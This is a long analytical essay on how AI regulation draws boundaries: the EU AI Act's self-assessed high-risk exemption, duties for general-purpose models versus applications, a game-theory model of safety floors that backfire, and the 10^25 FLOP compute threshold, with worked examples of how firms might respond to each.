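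Gonzalez and Newberger think the FDA has often been too cautious about low-risk software, but they still worry about programs that give doctors risk scores without proper validation. Congress could keep such programs exempt from review before sale and require their developers to report serious errors afterward. Developers would still avoid most of the cost and delay of review, and the FDA would find out whether doctors were catching the mistakes.

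## The EU list of high-risk uses and its self-assessed exemption

The EU AI Act also exempts some software that only prepares a human decision. A provider decides for itself whether its system qualifies, but if it claims the exemption, it must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database. These duties do not apply until 2 December 2027, when the high-risk duties that the exemption lifts also begin. Anything companies have done about the exemption so far is preparation, and nobody can yet observe how they behave under it.

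### Two routes into the high-risk class

The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online copy of the Act's classification rule from before the 2026 amendment, sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first applies to a system that is a product covered by one of the EU product safety laws in Annex I, such as a lift, toy or medical device, or a safety component of such a product. The system is high-risk in this way only if an outside body must also assess the product before it goes on sale.

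The second route is a list of uses in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The list covers only specific uses within each area. In employment, for example, it includes software for choosing among applicants, deciding on promotions or dismissals, and monitoring workers' performance.

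Classification depends heavily on the system's intended purpose. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, defines this as the use the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. According to draft guidance from the European Commission, ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough to avoid high-risk classification if the provider's marketing promotes those uses. A customer that repurposes an exempt system for a use on the list can become subject to the provider's duties.

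### The four conditions of the filter

Article 6(3) contains the exemption, which lawyers call the filter. It applies only to the uses in Annex III, so the maker of a medical device can't use it to avoid the product route. A listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, which includes not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The provider must show that it intends the system for at least one of four kinds of task. The examples in the table come from the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May.

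| Condition | Example that could qualify | Example that would not |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorts school applications by the grade applied for | Labels documents "useful" or "less useful" to the person deciding |
| Improving the result of finished human work | Flags contradictions in a completed decision | Proposes a substantially different solution |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, or deviations from them | Compares completed benefit checks for quality control | Compares hiring decisions while evaluating the recruiters' personal characteristics |
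| Preparatory task | Finds the legal provisions relevant to a benefits case | Recommends how to decide that case |

Once a system meets one of the exemption's conditions, nobody separately assesses how risky it is, and the European Commission accepts that some risk may remain. The exemption therefore uses the type of task as a proxy for risk. A program that sorts school applications by grade performs a procedural task even if it loses one application in fifty, and losing a child's application harms the child at least as much as a low score would. The Commission tries to limit this problem by interpreting the conditions narrowly and in light of the general requirement that the system not materially influence the decision.

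Adding a human reviewer does not make a system exempt, because the Commission looks at what the provider intends the system to do. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is minor. By contrast, whether New York City's hiring law covers a tool depends on how much weight the employer gives its output.

A system that profiles people can't qualify for the exemption, whichever condition it might otherwise meet. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Drawing conclusions about people from their age or height can be profiling, though just sorting them by those facts isn't necessarily. The rule therefore excludes most software that judges individuals from the exemption.

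Under the draft, a program that audits past hiring decisions for bias is exempt if it uses anonymized data, but high-risk if it evaluates identifiable recruiters. This gives providers a reason to anonymize the data, which protects the recruiters' privacy, but also a reason to avoid building a tool that could identify which recruiter discriminates.

### The paper trail and the incentive to claim

Before selling an exempted system, the provider must write an assessment and register the system. The European Commission expects the assessment to describe the system's intended purpose, explain why the system falls under Annex III, name the exemption condition it meets, and explain why it does no profiling. National authorities can ask for this document and reclassify the system. They can also fine the provider if they find that it misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk rules.

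Suppose that complying would cost €400,000, the upper estimate that Yew and colleagues cite, and that the fine for a deliberate false claim would be €2 million, an invented figure. A provider that authorities catch pays the fine and then has to comply anyway, so it loses €2.4 million. It would still come out ahead, on average, if the chance of being caught were below one in six:

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 2) ≈ 17%

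A provider with an honest but weak argument risks even less. If authorities reject its claim without fining it, it pays the €400,000 it would have paid at the start. Legal fees, damage to its reputation and having to rebuild a product already on sale may deter it, but the fine won't. The filter therefore depends on authorities checking claims often, and the database gives them a list of claims to check.

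### A CV tool, first as a ranker and then as a sorter

Imagine software that compares each job applicant's CV with the job description, scores it out of 100 and shows recruiters a ranked list, which they are free to ignore. Its provider then redesigns it to copy qualifications, employers and dates from the CVs into standard fields, and recruiters search the resulting database themselves.

| Question | Ranking version | Sorting version |
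|---|---|---|
| Is the use in Annex III? | Yes, it evaluates candidates | Yes, it processes job applications for recruitment |
| Does the recruiter's final say exempt it? | No | No |
| Is the task narrow and procedural? | No, a score is a value judgment | Yes, it only reorganizes information |
| Does it improve finished human work or check past decisions? | No, it acts before anyone has assessed the candidate | No, for the same reason |
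| Is the task preparatory? | No, it evaluates each candidate | Yes, if the evaluation is left to recruiters |
| Does it profile people? | Yes, it uses personal data to judge their suitability | No, if it draws no conclusions about them |
| Result | High-risk | Exempt, with an assessment and registration |

The European Commission includes both kinds of tool among its examples and classifies them this way. Its reasoning for the sorter is slightly muddled, because it calls the task "narrow procedural" but cites the provision on preparatory tasks. The result is the same under either condition.

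The search function is harder to classify. Suppose a recruiter searches 300 applications for "project manager", gets 120 results and reads the first 30. If the results appear in order of arrival, the software has not evaluated anyone. If it puts the best matches first, it is ranking candidates again, and the 90 applicants further down are effectively rejected. The Commission treats a tool as high-risk if recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and the tool generates a shortlist from online profiles and CV databases. The Commission does not explain exactly when a searchable database becomes such a tool.

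Whether the redesign counts as regulatory arbitrage depends on whether the provider really removes the ranking. If the provider keeps it under the name "sort by relevance", little has changed except the description. Removing it changes the substance of the product, as lawmakers wanted, but applicants then depend on how the recruiter searches and reads. That may be fairer or less fair than the old score, and the filter does not require anyone to compare the two.

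Some software falls outside the list and leaves even less of a record. The Commission treats a program that ranks job vacancies for a job seeker as outside Annex III, because the job seeker controls it and the employer never sees the results. If an employment agency uses a program to match the same people with the same vacancies, that program is high-risk. The distinction is reasonable, since the agency's program can shut someone out of a job. But a provider that considers its product outside the list has no duty to register it, whereas one that uses the filter must first concede that its product is on the list. Providers that could argue either way will probably prefer to say that their products are not on the list.

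### Splitting a system into exempt parts

The provider of the CV tool could also sell two products, one that extracts information from CVs and another that turns that information into a score. The first would qualify for the filter if authorities looked at it alone. A provider could also divide the scoring among several modules, each with a task small enough to look procedural.

In its draft guidelines, the European Commission treats several AI systems as one if their combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. An exemption for one module does not apply if the whole arrangement influences key aspects of such a decision. The same applies to agentic systems, in which AI programs carry out linked steps and coordinate with each other. An agent that collects CVs, another that checks references and a third that drafts a shortlist would together be one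 high-risk recruitment system.

Parts that are "genuinely separable" can stay exempt if they don't feed into the decision. A plausible example is an interview scheduler that receives only the names of people a recruiter has already chosen. A CV parser is a harder case because every later step depends on its output. If it misreads a foreign degree, the scoring module will mark the candidate down.

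The wording on agents is also inconsistent. One paragraph covers linked components only if they serve a high-risk purpose together. Another says a system cannot use the filter if it belongs to a complex interconnected system "such as agentic AI systems", without clearly repeating that limit. Read literally, the second paragraph would make a harmless calendar tool high-risk because an agent uses it for recruitment. Applying the first paragraph's limit makes more sense, but providers will want the final version to confirm it.

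Treating the parts as one system works best when one company sells all of them. When an employer buys a parser from one company and a scoring program from another, the sellers may not know that their products are being used together. If the employer gives an exempt product a high-risk purpose, it could take on the responsibilities of a provider. The European Commission is preparing separate guidelines on how responsibilities pass between companies in such cases.

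Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #32* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that modular design "does not open a path around high-risk classification". This fairly summarizes the Commission's position, but its guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with final authority. The Act required the guidelines by 2 February 2026, but the draft came out three and a half months later. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, the Commission extended its consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of the year. It appears not to have published one by early December.

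### How the filter entered the law

The Commission's April 2021 proposal had no such exemption, so any system intended for a use listed in Annex III was high-risk. This rule was simple, but it risked regulating a minor office tool as strictly as software that decides who gets a job.

The member states' governments wanted to narrow the high-risk class, and their common position, agreed in the Council of the EU in December 2022, left out systems whose output was "purely accessory" to a decision. In June 2023 the European Parliament proposed that a listed system be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk. A provider that believed its system did not would have to notify the authorities, who would have three months to object. Negotiators then replaced these general tests with specific conditions.

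In September 2023 more than a hundred civil society organizations called for a return to the 2021 approach. They argued that companies should not decide whether the law's duties applied to them. A company could save money by understating its product's risk, which would put more careful competitors at a disadvantage, and authorities in different countries might judge the same claim differently. In October the news outlet Euractiv reported that Parliament's own legal service expected the draft conditions to create legal uncertainty and thought they fitted poorly with the law's aim of addressing risk.

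The final text of June 2024 kept self-assessment and added safeguards, including an absolute bar on exempting systems that profile people. It also replaced the advance notice to authorities in Parliament's version with registration in a database. An authority would have received every exemption claim under Parliament's version, with a deadline for answering it, but now has to decide which database entries are worth investigating.

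The strongest argument for the filter is that it spares low-risk tools. The European Commission's examples from recruitment include programs that schedule interviews, send acknowledgment emails with the applicant's name and pronouns, or check whether a lawyer's bar membership number is genuine. Requiring a risk-management system and extensive technical documentation for an email program would cost money and protect hardly anyone. It would also leave authorities less time to inspect more dangerous systems.

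Small changes can move a tool out of this harmless group. A program that writes a job description from a recruiter's list of required skills is exempt, but one that chooses the skills itself is high-risk, because those requirements influence who can get the job. Here the boundary follows the risk fairly well. A provider that makes recruiters choose the skills has removed the function that worried lawmakers, although a hurried recruiter might paste in a list from another AI program.

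### How many systems the class covers

Early estimates of the size of the high-risk class varied widely. In its 2021 impact assessment, the Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk. For the 2022 *AI Act Impact Survey*, the German initiative appliedAI and other European AI organizations asked 113 start-ups about their products, and about a third expected to be in the high-risk class.

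In 2023 appliedAI examined individual systems for *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*. It tried to classify 106 AI systems used in business:

| Classification | Share of the 106 systems |
|---|---|
| High-risk | 18% |
| Not high-risk | 42% |
| Unclear | 40% |

The high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%, depending on how the unclear cases turned out. Many of the unclear cases concerned employment, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and product safety. The systems were not a random sample of the European market, and appliedAI works with companies that would have to follow the rules. The study came out before negotiators had settled the filter and long before the guidelines existed, so its figures do not describe the present law.

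The large unclear group still matters for incentives because a provider that can defend either classification can choose the cheaper one without lying or changing its product. Clear guidelines shrink this group, and the dozens of worked examples in the 2026 draft would probably have settled many of the cases. But each example also shows providers what an exempt product looks like.

### What the Digital Omnibus changed

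The Digital Omnibus on AI, an EU amending regulation of July 2026, delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for listed uses and by a year for regulated products, partly because companies still lacked technical standards for complying. The European Parliament's research service reports that Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one relevant standard in October 2026, and the rest were still in development.

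The delay also exempts some older systems because of their launch date. If a provider lawfully puts even one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A company that launches its CV-ranking tool in November 2027 could sell it to new customers for years, while a competitor that launches an identical tool in January 2028 would have to comply at once. Systems intended for public authorities lose this exemption on 2 August 2030.

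The deadline creates a notch in time, which gives providers an incentive to hurry products to market before it and to avoid major redesigns afterward, including ones that would make the product safer. Software companies may find it hard to avoid redesigns, because customers expect frequent improvements. Both responses are predictions, and a product launch in 2027 would be weak evidence of either, since AI companies launch products regularly.

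The amendment narrowed the product route, but the route still covers some components that are not intended for safety. The new definition of "safety component" refers to the purpose that the provider determines, but it also includes any component whose failure would endanger health and safety, whatever its purpose. Freshfields cites the draft guidelines' example of software that makes a household gas appliance burn fuel more efficiently. Its purpose is to save energy, but a malfunction could produce carbon monoxide or cause an explosion, so it may still be a safety component.

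A provider therefore can't avoid the high-risk category just by describing such software as a convenience feature. It would also have to argue that a malfunction would be harmless, which an engineer can test. The malfunction test is a useful model for other regulatory boundaries because it depends on what the product can do.

The European Union removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and told the Commission to add equivalent ones to machinery law by August 2028. If the Commission does so, AI in machines will still have to meet such requirements, mostly under machinery law rather than the AI Act.

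### Registration survived, without the reasons

The Commission's November 2025 Omnibus proposal would have removed the requirement to register exempted systems, so that providers only had to keep their own assessment on file. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026 that this would weaken accountability and encourage unjustified claims of exemption.

Lawmakers kept registration, which the European Union's regulation calls "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability". However, they shortened the form by deleting the short summary of why the provider considers the system not high-risk and the list of member states where the system is available. The entry will still include the system's name, its intended purpose and the filter condition the provider relies on.

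The loss of the summary matters more. A public entry for the CV sorter might state that it organizes applications and performs a narrow procedural task. A journalist or rejected applicant could not learn from that entry why the provider thinks the tool's search results do not rank people. An authority could request the full assessment, but it would first need a reason to single out this entry from what may be thousands. Omitting the summary saves the provider little, because it has to write down its reasons anyway.

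Even so, the database should limit the kind of null compliance that researchers found in New York City, because a provider that relies on the exemption without registering breaches a specific duty. The problem will remain with providers that consider their systems outside Annex III altogether.

### Behavior before the duties begin

Companies may be preparing to use the exemption. The Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald writes in its *Employment Spotlight* that many organizations have looked to it as a possible way out of the high-risk class, and warns that the draft guidelines offer them limited relief. This is the firm's impression of its market, and it gives no count and names no products. It suggests that companies want the exemption, but not that they have redesigned or relabelled anything to get it. Some of those organizations may also have tools that deserve it.

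Better evidence should be available once registration begins. If many providers of recruitment software claim that their products perform "preparatory" tasks, researchers could compare these descriptions with the products' earlier advertising. A tool advertised in 2026 as finding the "top 5 candidates" but registered in 2028 as only organizing CVs would deserve an inspection to test whether it still ranks candidates.

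The Commission can also adjust the filter, but evidence for loosening it will be easier to get than evidence for tightening it. Under Article 6, the Commission may add or modify conditions if there is "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must delete a condition if similar evidence shows that this is needed to protect people. Companies have a reason to collect and submit evidence that their systems are low-risk. Evidence for deleting a condition would have to come from harm caused by exempted systems, whose providers do not have to report serious incidents under the high-risk rules.

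## Regulating the application but not the underlying model

Many AI systems listed in Annex III run on general-purpose models, which come under separate, mostly lighter rules. A company might therefore present a product for a high-risk use as a general-purpose one. Even a model maker that describes its product honestly might spend less on safety if it expects the companies that build on the model to make up the difference.

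### An AI tutor under two descriptions

Suppose a company sells schools an AI tutor that explains mathematics, sets exercises and marks tests that count toward pupils' final grades. Annex III includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes, so the tutor is high-risk. The company could instead offer the same technology as a general assistant for writing, coding and study, and some schools might happen to use it for marking.

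*The EU Artificial Intelligence Act and Its Implications for AI in Education* (Limante, 2026), a presentation by a legal officer at the European Commission's AI Office, lists the duties of companies and schools that provide or use high-risk systems. The table compares these with the duties for a general-purpose model below the systemic-risk threshold.

| | Tutor sold for grading pupils | General-purpose model that schools happen to use |
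|---|---|---|
| Company, before release | Risk management, data quality, logging, human oversight, accuracy, cybersecurity, a conformity assessment and registration | Technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
| Company, after release | Monitoring and reports of serious incidents | No comparable duties |
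| School | Human oversight, staff training and logs; public schools also register their use | No high-risk duties, unless its own use makes it a provider |

The difference in duties after release matters most for finding hidden risks. Meyers, Schnurr and Larouche (2025), in *The AI Act and Technological Neutrality*, a think-tank paper supported by Amazon, Microsoft and others, point out that the Act does not require makers of these models to exchange information about serious incidents with the companies that build on them. If a model regularly gave dyslexic pupils unfairly low marks, its maker would have no duty to look for the pattern.

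Yew and colleagues argue that these differences reward the company for describing its product as general-purpose, since it keeps its access to schools, and perhaps the same influence over pupils, with fewer requirements. They add in a footnote that this may already be happening, and cite technologies described as general-purpose that companies also offer for education. But these examples do not show that any company chose the description to avoid regulation, because a chatbot may in fact be general-purpose, and schools are an obvious market for one.

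The argument is also legally weak, because a model becomes part of an AI system once a company adds a chat window and sells it to schools, and the system rules then apply alongside the model rules. Calling the product a model therefore isn't enough to keep it out of the high-risk class. The company has to show that grading pupils is not part of the system's intended purpose.

### When tutoring counts as assessment

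Many AI tutors are probably not high-risk, so their developers would not need to describe them differently. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) distinguish summative evaluation, which counts toward a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps a pupil improve. Only summative evaluation makes a system high-risk under this part of the list, so a program that corrects a pupil's pronunciation is not covered as long as teachers don't use the results for grading.

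The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a web page of examples, describes a learning assistant that gives pupils feedback and writes a report at the end of each unit. The assistant is high-risk because teachers use the reports to help decide grades. Its provider might respond by removing the suggested grade from the reports and leaving only a list of strengths and weaknesses. A teacher could still turn "weak on fractions" into a low mark, so this change alone should not be enough to take the assistant out of the high-risk category. The provider would also have to stop presenting the reports as a basis for grades.

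The boundary is less clear for a tutor that decides what a pupil studies next. Annex III expressly includes evaluations used to steer learning, and the draft mentions recommending remedial lessons as one possible use. Yet the draft also says that systems that adapt the difficulty of course material should not be high-risk. A tutor that keeps giving a pupil easier exercises could hold that pupil back for a year without producing a grade. If it recommended a lower-level course to the school, it could be high-risk under a separate item in Annex III, which covers assessing the appropriate level of education.

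### The draft rule on broad marketing

The European Commission proposes a rule that would make it much less useful for providers to describe products that can grade pupils as general-purpose. A system's intended purpose would include high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude those uses, especially if the system is capable of them and the provider could reasonably foresee them. An assistant advertised for "any task", with no mention of schools, could therefore be high-risk because it can grade essays.

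DLA Piper, in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), interprets this as effectively presuming that broadly marketed systems have high-risk purposes. The firm notes that many providers advertise general-purpose products for recruitment and public-sector decisions, which makes the presumption hard to rebut. To do so, a provider would have to clearly exclude such uses in its advertising, instructions, contracts and technical documents, and give examples consistent with those exclusions.

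This is a strong answer to Yew and colleagues, but a court might reject it. Under the Act, intended purpose depends on the provider's own materials, and there is a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for foreseeable uses outside that purpose. A provider that never mentioned grading could argue that the draft wrongly treats a use as intended merely because it is foreseeable.

If the rule does hold, it gives providers a reason to describe their products more narrowly. Yew and colleagues also predict this, because a narrower description makes the provider's duties more likely to pass to customers. A company could write "not for grading" in all its materials while selling an assistant that grades any essay a teacher pastes into it. A school that used it for grading might then have to document and test a model it did not build and cannot inspect. Blocking grading requests would be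 a more substantial change and would put fewer schools in that position.

### A game between a model maker and a specialist

Giving safety duties to one company can also affect how much other companies invest in safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies this with a game between G, which makes a general-purpose model, and D, a specialist that adapts the model for a particular use. In the tutor case, D would be an education company that builds its product on G's model.

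1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level, or floor, for G, D or both.
2. G and D agree how to share the revenue.
3. G builds a model with safety level g, or abandons the project.
4. D raises safety to a final level s, or abandons the project. If either firm withdraws, both earn nothing.

In the simplest version, safety is the only quality that matters, and customers pay more for a safer product:

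G's profit = δrs − c₀g²

D's profit = (1 − δ)rs − c₁(s − g)²

Here r is the revenue from each unit of safety, δ is G's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ are the firms' cost coefficients. Each firm's cost rises with the square of the safety it adds, so adding twice as much costs four times as much. If r = 2, the firms split revenue equally and both cost coefficients are 1, then G's profit is s − g² and D's is s − (s − g)².

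D moves last. Each unit of safety brings D one unit of revenue, so D adds safety until the next unit would cost more than it brings in, which happens at 0.5. G expects D to add 0.5 whatever G does, and makes the same calculation for itself. Without regulation, G supplies 0.5, final safety is 1.0 and each firm earns 0.75.

### How a weak floor lowers safety

Suppose the regulator requires D's finished product to reach 0.9. This reduces safety by 10% from its current level of 1.0, because G can now supply none, knowing that D must raise the product to 0.9 or leave the market. D complies because it still earns a profit of 0.9 − 0.9² = 0.09 after doing all the work. G's profit rises to 0.90 because it gives up only 0.10 in revenue and saves 0.25 in costs.

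The same calculation shows which floors backfire. If G supplies nothing and D just meets a floor θ, G earns θ and D earns θ − θ². G earns more than it would without regulation when θ is above 0.75, and D does not lose money as long as θ is at most 1.0. Every floor between 0.75 and 1.0 therefore lowers safety, while raising G's profit and cutting D's by at least three quarters.

| Floor | Safety supplied by G | Final safety | G's profit | D's profit |
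|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 on D | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 on D | 0 | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 1.2 on D | 0.10 | 1.2 | 1.19 | 0 |
| 0.6 on G | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 0.6 on G and 1.2 on D | 0.60 | 1.2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A stricter safety floor on the application developer (D) alone can raise safety, but D still supplies most of it. When the floor is 1.2, the model maker (G) supplies just enough safety to keep D in business and takes all the profit. Model makers in this game therefore have a reason to support rules that apply only to applications.

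Laufer and colleagues prove that every game of this kind has some weak floor on D that backfires, provided both firms get part of the revenue. When the floor is only slightly below the unregulated safety level, G loses very little revenue by letting safety fall to the floor, but can save a substantial part of its costs.

This differs from regulatory arbitrage because no firm in the game mislabels a product or breaks a rule. A supervisor that checked only D would find full compliance and miss that G had stopped contributing.

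### Floors on both firms

Laufer and colleagues also prove that the right pair of floors can raise safety and leave both firms better off. In the example, G must supply at least 0.6 and the finished product must reach 1.2. Each firm then contributes 0.6 and earns 0.84, compared with 0.75 without regulation.

The firms could have agreed to do this themselves, but D would have had a reason to break the agreement. Once G had supplied 0.6, D could add only 0.5 and earn 0.85 instead of 0.84. G would then earn 0.74, less than it would have earned without the agreement. Regulation solves this by making both promises enforceable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some companies call for regulation of their own industry.

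The EU AI Act lies somewhere between a floor on D and floors on both D and G. Meyers and colleagues note that suppliers of components for high-risk systems, including makers of general-purpose models, must agree in writing to share information and provide assistance. These duties help D comply, but do not require G's model to reach any particular level of safety. The additional duties for models with systemic risk are closer to a floor on G.

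### How much depends on the assumptions

The backfiring result is a theorem about a model. Laufer and colleagues have not tested it on firms, and the figures above do not estimate how much safety a real law would remove. The result is most useful as a warning about a possible response, and its assumptions suggest when that response is likely.

The game measures safety on one scale, so D can replace whatever G leaves out. In practice, a tutoring company could add tests of marking accuracy but might be unable to remove a bias that G's model learned in training. If D could not meet the floor without G's help, G would have to keep contributing. Higher costs for D are not enough to prevent backfiring. If D's cost coefficient were 4 instead of 1, safety without regulation would be 0.625, but a floor of 0.6 would still lead G to cut its contribution from 0.5 to about 0.21, and final safety would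 fall to 0.6.

Laufer and colleagues also simulated a version in which firms invest in both safety and performance. They solved 49,686 games with different safety floors and revenue shares, and again found that regulation backfired when the floor was slightly below the unregulated safety level and applied mainly to D. This version still treats all kinds of safety as interchangeable.

A safety floor also backfires only if it is below the level of safety that firms would choose anyway. Regulators usually act because they think current safety is too low, so they may set the floor above that level. But one rule can cover many markets with different levels of safety. In an example with one model maker and three specialists, a single floor lowered safety in two of the three markets, and total safety fell.

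Fixed revenue shares make the worked example more pessimistic. In the full game, the firms negotiate after they know the floor, so D could refuse a deal that left it with 0.09. If they chose the split that maximized the product of their profits, a standard assumption called Nash bargaining, D would receive about 80% of the revenue at a floor of 0.9. G would still supply about 0.2 and safety would stay at 1.0, but G would now be the firm that lost money. Backfiring would begin only at a floor of about 0.93. However, Laufer and colleagues did find backfiring under several bargaining rules when they set the floor 2% below the unregulated level. A small education company that depends on one model maker may also have little power to negotiate such a favorable split.

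The game also assumes perfect enforcement, so D either complies or leaves the market. Poor enforcement can lower average safety even though it gives G a reason to contribute more. If D had a 50% chance of being able to ignore the 0.9 floor, G would no longer rely on D completely and would supply 0.25. But D would add only 0.5 whenever it ignored the rule, so average safety would fall to about 0.83.

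Finally, G faces no lawsuits or reputational damage in the game, and loses only revenue when the final product is less safe. In the worked example, G earns only 0.15 more by cutting its contribution to zero than by supplying 0.5. If it expected an unsafe model to cost it more than that in compensation or lost customers elsewhere, it would not stop investing altogether. A model maker has more to lose in this way if its name appears on the tutor than if pupils and teachers never hear about its model.

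## The EU training-compute threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and this threshold mainly determines which models are subject to the Act's extra duties for systemic risk. A developer that stays below the threshold has to document its model but doesn't have to investigate what large-scale harm the model could cause.

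### How a model enters and leaves the class

Article 51 of the EU AI Act (official European Commission copy, as of 27 July 2026) puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Regulators can't easily measure these capabilities before a model exists, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy.

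A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that it will cross the threshold. This can happen before training starts, because developers reserve computing power in advance. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider can then contest the classification, but it must produce evidence, such as test results, that its model is not among the most advanced. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. It can't cite its safeguards as grounds for exemption, because the Commission considers them a way to manage systemic risk.

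The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in the Act's Annex XIII include the model's size, its results on tests, how autonomously it can act, and how many businesses in the EU use it. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

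Providers in the class must evaluate their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the machines that hold it from cyberattacks. They also have the documentation and copyright duties of other general-purpose models. The Commission uses a second threshold, 10^23 FLOP, to help decide whether a model is general-purpose. The lighter tier therefore covers roughly a hundredfold range of training compute.

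### The arithmetic for two models

For many language models, the guidelines estimate training compute from the number of parameters and the amount of training text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3, both from 2024, are outdated now, but their developers published the figures needed to calculate training compute.

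| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters used for each token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Estimated training compute | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Position | 3.8 times the threshold | a third of the threshold |

The guidelines offer the formula for "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to only a few of its experts, so using its total of 671 billion parameters in the formula would count operations that the chips never performed. The result would be 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the model above the threshold instead of below it.

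A developer can instead multiply the number of chips by the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. DeepSeek reported using 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours to train V3. The guidelines' example for the H100, which has the same peak speed, assumes 989 trillion operations per second and 50% utilization. On those assumptions, V3 took 5.0 × 10^24 FLOP, which is higher than the first estimate but half the threshold. The Commission accepts any method that the provider believes is accurate to within 30%.

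In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 88.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 88.6% for Llama 3.1 405B. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, V3 scored 59.1% and Llama 51.1%. By these measures the two models were about equally capable, although training V3 took less than a tenth of the compute. The tests don't measure danger, and DeepSeek chose which results to report. Even so, it is hard to see why only one of them should need a systemic-risk assessment.

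### What the guidelines count

The Act's preamble says that training compute includes compute used for work meant to improve a model before deployment, such as fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. The guidelines give more detail.

| Counts toward the total | Does not count |
|---|---|
| Operations that directly update the model's parameters | Tests that do not improve the model |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
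| Training earlier models whose weights the developer merges or reuses | Training a parent model used in distillation |
| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during reinforcement learning |
| | Research and failed experiments that only taught the developer something |

Several of these rules close gaps in what developers must count. For example, developers must count the compute used to generate synthetic training text, including text they discard. Suppose a model with 400 billion parameters generates 10 trillion tokens of such text, and the developer keeps the best tenth. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the developer must count about 8 × 10^24 FLOP, four fifths of the threshold, rather than the 8 × 10^23 FLOP used for the text it kept.

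The rule on reused weights stops a developer from splitting one long training run in two to stay under the threshold. Without it, a company could train a model with 6 × 10^24 FLOP, rename it, and train it with another 6 × 10^24. The Commission also treats everything a provider later builds on the same large pre-training run as the same model, and expects providers below the threshold to keep monitoring their total training compute.

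Excluding tests is sensible, because otherwise a developer near the threshold could stay under it by testing its model less. The exception for public data is practical, since nobody can reliably separate synthetic text from other text on the web. But a developer could publish a synthetic data set and then train on it without counting the compute that produced it. Publishing the data would also help its competitors, which may be enough to discourage this.

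### Ability that the total leaves out

The largest gap is distillation. For example, a parent model with 300 billion parameters might take 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. It could then generate 2 trillion of the 10 trillion tokens used to train a student model with 30 billion parameters.

| Step | Compute, FLOP | Counts for the student? |
|---|---|---|
| Training the parent | 5 × 10^25 | No |
| Writing the 2 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 | Yes, if they stay private |
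| Training the student | 1.8 × 10^24 | Yes |

The student's official total is 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP, less than a third of the threshold, although it learned from a parent model whose training compute was five times the threshold. If the developer also sells the parent, it has to assess the parent's risks, but the student may have different weaknesses.

It isn't clear that a student model always escapes the threshold. The guidelines list distillation among the techniques that blur the line between one model and another, and they define "model" broadly for that reason. The Commission could argue that a student made by the same company is a later version of its parent. But excluding the parent's training compute makes little sense unless the student has its own compute total. A student made by a different company is almost certainly a separate model. That company may not know how large the parent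 is, which makes it hard to count even the compute the parent used to write the student's training data.

Developers can also improve a model after the main training run with little extra compute. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) cites estimates that such changes can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the time, fine-tuning typically used around 1% of the compute of the main run, and the highest share Heim and Koessler knew of for an ordinary model was 14%. A model trained with 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP could then perform like one trained with at least 1.6 × 10^25, while its official total rose to at most 3.8 × 10^24. Heim and Koessler therefore saw little point in counting fine-tuning. The Commission's decision to count it looks better now that developers use far more compute for reinforcement learning.

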